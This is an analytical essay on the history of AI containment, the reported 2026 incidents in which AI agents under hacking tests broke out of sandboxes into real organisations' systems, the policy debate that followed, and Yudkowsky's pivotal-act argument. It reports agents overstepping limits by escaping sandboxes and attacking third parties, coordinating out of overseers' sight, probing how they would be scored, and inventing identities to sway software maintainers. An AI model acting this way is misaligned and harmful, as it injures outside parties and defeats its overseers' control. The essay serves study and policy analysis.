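# Opposite strategic conclusions drawn from the failure of AI containment

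## What AI containment was and how developers gave it up

AI containment, or AI boxing, is the practice of keeping an AI system isolated so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators control. For years it was a common first answer to the worry that a machine might outthink the people who built it. People assumed that nobody would release such a machine before they were sure it was safe. Containment was attractive because a developer who could rely on it could put off the harder problem of alignment, which is to build an AI system that pursues what its developers or users intend even when nothing forces it to.

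Developers connected their AI systems to the internet instead of keeping them isolated, and in 2026 several test environments that were meant to be closed failed to contain the systems being tested. People now cite these facts on different sides of a dispute about strategy. Some conclude that safety can come only from an aligned AI, or from one drastic act that stops everyone from building a dangerous one. Others conclude that governments waste their effort when they try to regulate AI.

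### The sealed machine and its gatekeeper

In the simplest version of the proposal, the AI runs on a computer with no network connection and communicates with the outside only through a single text terminal. A person at the terminal, called the gatekeeper, reads what the AI writes and can decide to release it. LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate, lists two challenges in its entry on boxing: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading the gatekeeper to let it out.

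Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the weak point in containment was the person guarding the AI. In a short dialogue he published in 2002, one speaker proposes keeping an AI on sealed hardware and insists that he could always say no to releasing it. The other replies that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text terminal, and offers to act it out. Yudkowsky had by then acted out this scenario twice, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He played the AI over a private chat channel for at least two hours, and agreed to pay the gatekeeper ten dollars in the first game and twenty in the second if he failed to get himself released.

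After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to repeat it. The person playing the AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but may not offer anything outside it, such as a real bribe. The gatekeeper must decide voluntarily to release the AI, so tricking him into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper may argue logically or illogically, simply refuse, or drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said, because Yudkowsky did not want onlookers to read the transcript and decide that they would have held out.

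Yudkowsky later played five such games, all with people who had approached him, and Justin Corwin played twenty-six, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong, both men talked their way out in many games and failed in others. The results cast doubt on the belief that a resolute person cannot be talked round, but they do not prove much more. Yudkowsky described them as "strictly anecdotal evidence", and outsiders cannot tell what persuaded his gatekeepers because the transcripts of his games are secret. Humans played the AI, so the games may well understate what a cleverer machine could manage. But a lone volunteer with a few dollars at stake is a poor stand-in for a laboratory that requires several people to approve a release. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try.

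### What researchers proposed

Academic writers treated the box as an engineering problem, and most were pessimistic about it but did not dismiss it. The philosopher David Chalmers considered raising an AI inside a virtual world from which it could not influence ours. He also recognized that the plan was flawed, because anyone who observes the virtual world lets information out of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless".

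In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) restated for AI what security researchers call the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from passing on information without permission. (The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours.) He ranked the possible kinds of contact between an AI and its operators from unrestricted conversation to none, and recommended a narrow range in between. He hoped only that a better protocol might delay the harm while people still got some benefit from the AI.

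In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied precautions for what they called an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. Operators could catch the oracle lying by including questions whose answers they already knew. They could set up honeypots, resources that the AI would want but had orders not to touch. They could also wipe its memory after each run, or put the same question to several different AIs and compare the replies. The three thought it unpromising to nest virtual worlds so that an AI that broke out of one would land in the next. They concluded that every project should use physical isolation but not rely on it alone. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* likewise calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" but warns that people may still fall for an oracle's manipulation or come to depend on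 it.

### Safe or useful

Suppose a company asks a boxed AI for a new drug. The AI has no network connection and can only print a formula. Chemists then make the compound, doctors prescribe it and a great many patients swallow it. Through the drug, the AI has acted on the world outside its box. The company cannot close this channel without giving up the drug, which was its reason for building the AI.

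Yudkowsky and Nate Soares generalise the point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that may speak only to one person, Alice. If Alice is to produce miraculous technology on its instructions, she will have to do many things she does not fully understand, and so act as the AI's arms and legs. Its operators could instead bury the computer under a dozen metres of concrete, which would make it completely safe but useless. This argument is better than the one from the role-playing games because it does not require the AI to corrupt the gatekeeper, whose job is already to hand over what the AI produces.

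The operators can narrow the channel. Yampolskiy suggested asking only "safe questions", those that a human could answer without the AI's help. For example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and has no reason to prefer either. The AI says which to try first. Its reply fits in a single bit, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message, and a malicious reply could at worst delay the cure by three years. Critics doubted that anyone could find many such questions worth asking, and they expected the operators to relax the rule gradually.

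In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an oracle with extremely limited output. It can report only that a given theorem is provable from the standard axioms of set theory, and a separate program checks the proof. People could very likely trust that one bit of output, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

How far the argument applies depends on whether people can check a contained AI's output. Drug trials catch many poisons, though they might miss a compound designed to do harm ten years later. If experts can verify an AI's work, there may be a middle range in which the system is clever enough to be worth consulting but not enough to fool them. Some participants in the forum debates defended such a range with the example of a textbook on alignment. Several copies of an AI, with no memory of one another, would each write one, and human experts would check the proofs,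 which is easier than finding them. Sceptics answered that any system able to write that book could also break computer security and model the people guarding it. Nobody has settled this dispute. The trade-off looks severe for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. It was much milder for the chatbots of the early 2020s, whose makers would mainly have lost customers by isolating them.

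### How practice left the box

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answered questions by using a text-only browser to search the web and follow links. Nineteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had written that an internet connection that can only request pages was something a real AI "could obviously use to get loose". WebGPT had a restricted form of that access and was far too weak to exploit it, but people on the forums began to ask whether an AI that can request web pages is already out of the box.

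In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let its commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, read current web pages, run code it had written, and use other companies' services to shop or book travel. Developers have since built agents, which carry out long tasks for users and routinely browse the web, execute code and handle email. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Microsoft and Apple have bundled AI that sees a customer's messages, photos and calendar into their products. Even new models are mostly trained on rented cloud computers connected to the internet, whether or not the models themselves can use the connection.

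Developers gave up containment for commercial reasons. An assistant that can read a customer's email is more useful than one that can't, and a company that held its system back could expect to lose business to a less careful competitor. Some researchers had pointed to high-frequency trading, where a human who approves each order is too slow to be useful, and predicted that owners would turn their oracles into free-acting agents for the same reason.

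Developers still isolate models in one setting, the sandbox, a closed computing environment in which they train or test a model. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote guidelines for such software, meant to let researchers study an intelligent program while guarding against information leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from within. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they had started from the uncertainty about what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do and what it would want, and had expected prudent teams to test theirs heavily before using it. But a sandbox holds a model only for a stage of its development, whereas the older proposal was to keep a capable AI inside until its makers had good reason to trust it, and permanently if they never did.

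### Three things that "containment failed" can mean

People who say that containment failed may mean one of three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that developers did not choose it, that they chose it and it did not work, or that it cannot work against a superintelligence.

There is ample evidence about whether developers chose containment, much of it in product announcements. This evidence helps explain developers' incentives and what companies do when no rule constrains them. It can't be used to judge how strong a well-designed containment system would be, because hardly anyone tried to keep a commercial system in one.

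The claim that containment failed where developers did choose it rests on incident reports, and the strength of each report depends on what the barrier was, who configured it and how the system got past it. An AI that discovers an unknown flaw in a carefully built sandbox is different from one that uses a network connection somebody forgot to close. It also matters whether a person or an AI broke the barrier. If Anyone Builds It supports its remark that limits on AI-run code "are regularly broken" with a 2024 paper that found twenty vulnerabilities in eleven software frameworks built around language models, nineteen of which allowed remote code execution. The flaws were serious, but security researchers found them. The breaches of 2026 are more relevant because AI systems themselves got out of test environments.

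No superintelligence has ever existed, so no incident can establish that containment cannot hold against one. The evidence has to come from theory and expert judgement. *On Controllability of AI*, also by Yampolskiy, cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement successfully, though this is well-informed opinion rather than proof. The same work discusses an attempted mathematical proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which runs roughly as follows.

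Suppose a computer could always calculate a function, Harm(R, D), that indicates whether running any program R on any input D will harm humans. We could then write a program that carries out an arbitrary harmless computation and, if that computation finishes, does something harmful. Applying Harm to this program would reveal whether the computation finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every computation. So Harm is not computable, and no containment program can rely on computing it to run all harmless programs and stop all harmful ones.

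The proof is sound, but as Yampolskiy observes, it covers only arbitrary programs. It rules out a single test that works for every possible program, but leaves open whether someone could verify that a particular program is safe. It also doesn't apply to the computer under the concrete, which contains every program by preventing all of them from doing anything. The obstacle appears only when operators want to benefit from the harmless programs, so the theorem is in effect a formal result closely related to the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

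The record of AI containment consists of a practice that developers abandoned and some sandboxes that leaked. The theory that a superintelligence would escape from any box may be correct, but its support comes from outside this record.

### Who gave up on the box

Several participants in AI-safety forums place some of the responsibility on the people who were most worried. In their account, Yudkowsky warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and technological optimists proposed putting it in a box. He explained persuasively why a box would not hold a superintelligence, and the optimists concluded that there was no point in bothering with one. These critics mostly accept what Yudkowsky said about superintelligence, but they object that safety advocates then let the subject drop and never demanded that companies such as OpenAI or DeepMind isolate their models. The companies therefore faced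 no pressure to take even simple precautions, such as always running a model inside a virtual machine and publishing the limits on its network access. The critics think ChatGPT's plugins might have arrived a year or two later, or never, if there had been such pressure, but they admit that nobody can know.

One of them recalls proposing that developers train a general AI on data with all references to humans and computers removed, keep it in a sandbox, and sell the games and artworks it produced. Safety-minded acquaintances objected that the plan would not work all the way up to the most extreme superintelligence. Some months later, they conceded that it sounded reasonable compared with what humanity was actually doing.

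If this account is right, the record is a poor test of restrictions, meaning voluntary or legal rules that limit what AI is built, how it is run or what it can reach. Someone has to impose a restriction before anyone can learn whether it works. No government ordered the makers of chatbots to keep them off the internet, and according to the critics, even the people most likely to support such an order didn't ask for one.

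Others reply that the history is wrong. They say many researchers agreed that no box would hold a steadily improving AI for long, but still favoured boxing as a temporary measure that might gain months or perhaps years. Some of these researchers objected to giving WebGPT access to the web. The published work partly supports this account: Yampolskiy's 2011 protocol was meant to gain time, *Thinking inside the box* recommended physical isolation in every project, and Babcock and colleagues were still writing guidelines for sandboxes in 2017. A few people who worked on oracles thought a box was worth having if its owner could use the delay to make the world safe before another organisation built an AI without one.

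The reply answers the charge that nobody favoured boxing. It is less effective against the charge that nobody pressed for it, since a paper on how to build a container puts no pressure on a company to use one. The critics' case also has a weakness, because it credits the forums with a good deal of influence over what companies do. The profits from connected products can explain the same behaviour without Yudkowsky's arguments, and at least one critic grants that OpenAI and its competitors would probably have resisted such pressure. The commercial explanation seems stronger, but it too describes companies that were free to do as they liked, so the effect of a binding rule remains uncertain.

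One camp concludes from this record that safety can come only from an aligned AI or from a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, because developers will not keep a dangerous AI isolated and could not if they tried. The other camp concludes that commercial pressure will do away with regulation meant to hold AI back, because it already did away with the most obvious precaution. The record alone does not establish either conclusion. The first also requires that no containment can hold a superintelligence and that no law could keep people from building one, and the second requires that companies would behave the same under a legal duty as they did without one.

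## The breaches of 2026 and the dispute over what they prove

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models undergoing hacking tests broke into the computers of real organisations that had no part in the tests. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies that ran the tests, though outside investigators also examined the largest case. Commentators mostly accept these accounts but disagree about whom to blame and whether a law would have helped.

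### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking skill before releasing them. One test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must turn into a working attack. In July OpenAI ran this test with tens of thousands of agents. It put each one in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open internet access, and it switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

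Agents began to reach the public internet on 8 July. Some went on to Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, these agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets between 11 and 13 July, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into one other outside service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

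METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to spend six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

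METR found that many of the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored. Early commentary had said they were stealing the answers to their test. An error in the test had made these agents' tasks impossible. Before the breach, they had already worked out the string of data that counted as a correct answer, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents would have passed by handing in the string.

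OpenAI set the dates that METR's inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosure. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so readers depend on OpenAI to explain why the sandbox failed. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

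OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training left notes for one another in a shared software service and used it to get onto the internet, and that an internal team saw some of this happen. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The service crashed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again a day later, and they went on to use a previously unknown flaw in the service. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up OpenAI's report as a record of signs that the company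 missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted its competitor Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs (each one attempt by a model at one task) in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

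All three happened in environments supplied by Irregular, a security-testing company that several developers use. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

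In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to gain further access. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

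The models differed in what they did when the evidence suggested that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning in all four runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. The research model stopped. Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, although others see the breaches of 2026 as closer to an alignment failure. Anthropic is assessing its own conduct, and its post contrasts that conduct favourably with OpenAI's.

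The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran them in a cyber range, a mock network built for hacking exercises, with the developers' filters against malicious use turned off. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious episode, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm outside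 the test.

OpenAI explains in a separate post why AISI called an OpenAI model's actions unsanctioned. The model was trying to complete its task, but it used real accounts and services outside the exercise's boundary, which the task did not require. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. At OpenAI, agents had been on the internet for eleven days before anyone noticed anything suspicious.

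### Why nobody should compare the rates

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 0.002%. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, almost four thousand times as much. These figures don't show that models hardly ever misbehave when their makers test them and often do when a government looks closely, or that internet access makes them thousands of times more dangerous.

Anthropic and AISI did not count the same thing. Anthropic's three incidents spanned six runs, so a rate per run would be about 0.004%. Anthropic also looked for cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation, whereas AISI counted any action outside the rules of the exercise, including failed attempts. Opening an account on a real website without permission, for example, could have counted towards AISI's total but not Anthropic's.

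The larger difference is in the number of runs that offered an opportunity for a break-in. Every AISI agent had internet access, but most of Anthropic's test environments are not connected to the internet, so models in them cannot reach a real company to attack it. The relevant figures are how many of the 141,006 runs actually had an open connection and how many of those ended in a break-in. Anthropic's post does not give the first figure. BTW Media adds that the runs differed in model, test, configuration and date, so 141,006 measures how much Anthropic searched and is not a valid denominator for a failure rate.

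According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company later widened its search and found a fourth incident. The number of known incidents rose by a third, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, to less than a millionth of one per cent, although the models had not become any safer.

The July attack also can't show how often an agent would be willing to attack a company. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) took part, but they can't be counted as separate trials because they were reading one another's messages. After one agent found a way in and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined. If the sandbox had kept them apart, as OpenAI intended, the number might have been far smaller.

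### Which cases were containment failures

EDRM warns against equating an agent that exceeds its instructions with one that escapes its sandbox, but people cite all of these events together as proof that containment does not work. An editor's note to the same article on ComplexDiscovery adds incidents at Meta, whose models also found an open connection, and at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 fetched the answers to a test from GitHub, a site for sharing code, because the list of addresses it was allowed to visit was too broad. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose widely read weblog already had a tag for accidental cyberattacks, quotes OpenAI's explanation of a second case at that company, in which a model in one of Irregular's tests exploited a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target.

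| Case | What the testers intended | What went wrong | Did containment fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A sandbox with one controlled route for fetching software | Agents broke through the controls | Yes, an AI system defeated a working barrier |
| Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | No internet access | The connection was open by mistake | Yes, but there was no barrier to defeat |
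| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Access to approved addresses only | The approved list was too wide | Partly, since the model used a route its testers had allowed |
| AISI's cyber range | Internet access | Agents went beyond the exercise | No, AISI had not tried to isolate them |

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular insists its case was not a "sandbox escape". That is a fair description of what the models did, since they used a channel that was already open. But it does not mean that containment held, because the operators did not know the channel existed.

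Only the Hugging Face case is good evidence that a current AI system can escape a sandbox that competent people built and trusted. That evidence is fairly strong, because OpenAI's agents also got past the controls in May and June, and did so again within days of a repair. The cases at Irregular are evidence of human error, since companies failed to check whether a hacking test was connected to the internet even though they had strong reasons to.

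### The kill-switch bill

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, saw the Hugging Face breach as a reason to give the government an off switch. On 23 July they introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover any company that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from an AI system it offers to others, if the computing power used to develop that system would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

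The company would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure, and an appeal would not suspend the order. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The sponsors do not want to stop AI development. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). They also want a law designed for restricting AI systems. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that they find it awkward to use export law, as the government did in June to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

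On the most natural reading of the bill, neither its duty to report nor its power to order a shutdown would have applied to the July breach. A covered incident includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, and the message board seems to fit that description. But the definition applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The drafters may not have had this case in mind, as the text is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

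The bill also faces a practical difficulty, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and on 27 June its staff decided that they did not need to. When it recognised the attack in July, the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI lacked the knowledge that something was wrong, or the willingness to act on what it knew, and an off switch provides neither. Still, a penalty of millions of dollars a day might have made the staff on call more cautious, and the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would matter more for a model that millions of people were already using. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on the same day, comes closer to addressing the problem, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training and internal use even if no incident had occurred.

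Whatever the bill's defects, its sponsors believe that a restriction can work. They concluded from the sandbox's failure that the government should add a control the company could not waive.

### Existing law and the fear of capture

David Pearce, a former legislative coordinator for regulatory agencies in Louisiana, opposed any new rules in response to the same breach. His Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Sam Altman got caught trespassing* (2026), compares OpenAI to the owner of a pet that has got into the neighbour's garden. He argues that courts have long known how to deal with trespass and can make OpenAI pay for the damage, including the cost of Hugging Face's investigation even if nothing was stolen.

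OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the industry might have to slow down. Pearce is suspicious of this remark, which he interprets as a request for regulation. He explains it with public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as self-interested like everyone else. On this view, large firms often welcome rules because they can afford the lawyers and paperwork, while new competitors cannot. His examples include insurers who helped write American health-care law and corn farmers who began promoting ethanol as good for the environment. He expects AI rules to entrench the current leaders in the same way.

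Pearce opposes regulation because he fears it would keep competitors out and so benefit OpenAI. This is almost the opposite of calling regulation futile, since rules that nobody obeyed would not keep competitors out. He also relies on a legal restraint himself, since he wants to make an example of OpenAI so that other companies will be more careful.

Liability can do this only if victims know about a breach and want to sue, and Pearce discusses neither condition. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted did not know that their systems had been broken into. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked the OpenAI team and called the episode "quite mind-blowing". If other victims are unaware of breaches or respond as he did, developers may not feel much pressure from the courts. This is a reason to add a duty to report incidents, which would make liability work better without the licensing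 hurdles that Pearce has in mind.

### Klonick on hype

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, also thinks that Congress is choosing the wrong tool, but she wants it to use others. She criticizes how OpenAI told the story. The company described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out of confinement, and she observes that such an apology is also an advertisement. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so helps to sell its products. Klonick does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach.

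She argues that how the breach is described shapes which remedy people choose. She thinks the evidence points to an ordinary firm that cut corners: it turned off its safeguards, set up its sandbox badly and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. A kill switch looks like the answer if the problem is a machine too powerful to hold, but it would fix none of these failures. Most existing and proposed rules do not cover the models a developer uses internally, which is where the breach occurred. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing practices, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for tests. She wants to get the choice right quickly because bad rules are hard to replace, and she cites website cookie notices as an example.

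Klonick was writing on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report. The ignored alarm and hasty restart described in the report strengthen her charge of carelessness. The report offers less support for her claim that someone had left the door open. By OpenAI's account, the agents used a flaw that neither it nor the software's maker had known about, and an auditor with a checklist might well have missed it. Her claim fits the incidents at Irregular much better. She would presumably reply that OpenAI is again the source for how clever its models were, and that METR did not investigate that part. But a company can be careless and also have a model that is unusually good at breaking out, and tests that switch off safeguards are more dangerous when both are true.

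In *Control Failure*, Blaine Dillingham, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, treats the breaches as a warning that people cannot control AI, a view Klonick rejects. Yet he, like Klonick, concludes that outsiders should watch what happens inside the laboratories, so the remedy may depend little on this dispute. A draft House bill would require licensed auditors to visit twice a year by default. Dillingham considers that far too seldom when capabilities jump every couple of months, and he asks for continuous monitoring.

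### Blaming the evaluators

Chris O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, takes the breakouts as a sign of "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) makes a more specific case for misconfiguration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that a model had compromised an outside organisation, and all three disclosures named the same three-year-old supplier, Irregular. The article treats the breaches as a single problem with a supplier on which everyone depended, rather than as three cases of rogue AI.

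Working conditions in the evaluation business make this plausible. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside testers who have to stay on good terms with the developers whose models they examine, and who get little time and limited access. Such a firm may not feel able to delay a test to check every network connection. But the developers shared the responsibility. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the connections before the tests and watched the logs during them.

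A careless supplier does not explain the summer's most important case, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own environment and Irregular was not involved. Nor does it explain AISI's results, since AISI had opened the connection deliberately. Where the explanation does apply, it is rather encouraging for anyone who wants rules. Inspectors can find a misconfigured network in a mandatory inspection, and if a handful of firms run the outside tests for the whole industry, a regulator would have few places to inspect.

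### Futility and cost

None of these four readings is a futility claim about regulation in general. The bill's sponsors think a restriction would work. Pearce thinks new rules would be unnecessary and would favour the wrong people. Klonick does make a futility claim about kill switches, which she says would not solve the problem, but she makes it in order to recommend other rules. Those who blame the evaluators have identified a fault that people can repair.

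The two kinds of objection are worth separating because different evidence counts against each. Suppose a government required an inspection of every sandbox and breaches then became rare. Anyone who had called the rule futile would have been wrong, but someone who had called it too expensive could still be right. Someone who feared it would protect large companies might feel vindicated, since only those companies could afford the inspections. So a person who moves from "this rule would cost too much" to "this rule would not work" needs new evidence for the second claim, and the alarm caused by the breaches is not enough.

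One can argue from the breaches that laws requiring containment would be futile. OpenAI wanted its sandbox to hold, had strong commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the agents escaped again within days. On this view, a law can only order a company to do what OpenAI was already trying to do, without making the company any better at it.

The argument for futility rests on a weak assumption, that OpenAI was trying as hard as a company under a legal duty would. Its staff let a test continue after an alarm, and it restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a central service. The leaders responsible for dealing with incidents had not grasped that the agents were communicating with one another, and a rule could have required them to stop and find out. AISI's experience also suggests that good monitoring limits the damage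 even when agents have internet access. A defender of futility can answer that people will always make such mistakes and that more capable models will need fewer mistakes to escape. That may be true, but it is a forecast about future models, and the breaches of 2026, like the earlier retreat from containment, happened under almost no legal duties.

The case for futility relies heavily on commercial pressure, so the developers' response to the breaches is also relevant. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.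 On 20 September, an agent in training got past another network filter. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Companies in a fierce race accepted some delay after an accident frightened or embarrassed them. But no statute required them to stop, and OpenAI resumed its largest training run less than six weeks after it disclosed the breach.

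## Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act, and the objections to it

A company that pauses its own training does not stop anyone else from continuing. Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument on this problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expected artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He concluded that somebody would have to align a very powerful AI and use it to prevent all others from building an unaligned one. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, two AI-safety researchers who shared much of his alarm, rejected that conclusion and saw more hope in persuading governments and other companies.

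### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky calls the essay poorly organised, and the argument is spread over several of its numbered items. The summary below puts it in order.

1. Containment works only on relatively weak AI systems, because the people who operate the box are not secure (item 36).
2. About two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with its AI, five others will be able to as well (item 4).
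3. If the powerful developers all hold back together, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops across the whole Earth (item 4).
4. A developer that builds only a weak, safe AI does not stop the others from building a stronger one (item 5).
5. Nothing that a weak, safe AI could do would stop them either (item 7).
6. So somebody must align an AI strong enough to perform a pivotal act, and must use it while few others have such an AI (item 6).

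The first premise rules out using a powerful AI without aligning it. Yudkowsky compares the gatekeeper to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics he has never heard of. People understand their own minds about as poorly, so a superintelligence could influence a gatekeeper by means he would not recognise even if he saw the plan. Yudkowsky adds in item 30 that the operators cannot solve the problem by checking the AI's advice before following it. If they could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI that produced it would be much weaker than they are in that field, and too weak to save the world.

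Yudkowsky bases the second premise on the spread of GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train AI, and on the steady publication of better algorithms. Every year a weaker group with less computing power can do what only the leader could do before. He gives no calculation for "two years" and "five others", but the argument would still hold with somewhat different numbers, as long as the leader's head start is short and at least one of those who catch up is careless.

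The fourth premise applies the old trade-off between safety and usefulness to competition between AI projects. Yudkowsky observes that a sponge is very safe, but building one would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In the fifth premise, he answers people who hope that a modest task would be enough. Such a task would have to be easy enough for a harmless AI, powerful enough to stop every other project, and beyond what people can already do without AI. He thinks that nobody has found one because none exists. His example of an inadequate task is having a language model post well-informed arguments on Twitter to improve public debate.

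The argument also relies on Yudkowsky's account, elsewhere in the essay, of what an unaligned AI could do. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent system with an internet connection could email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, persuade someone to mix the results, and so obtain molecular machines that kill everyone at once. If this is roughly right, people will not be able to learn from the first serious failure, so they must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. A reader who expects an unaligned AI to do great but limited harm has much less reason to accept the sixth step, because the survivors could respond with new rules and better engineering.

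Yudkowsky describes what humanity would have to do to survive, but does not claim that anyone is about to do it. Most of the essay explains why nobody is on course to align such an AI, even by his low standard of a less than even chance that it kills more than a billion people. He doubts that developers will succeed in time, but thinks they probably could with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. The exception in the third premise also allows another way to survive, a worldwide halt. He gave this option no more than a clause in 2022, though he later campaigned for an international ban.

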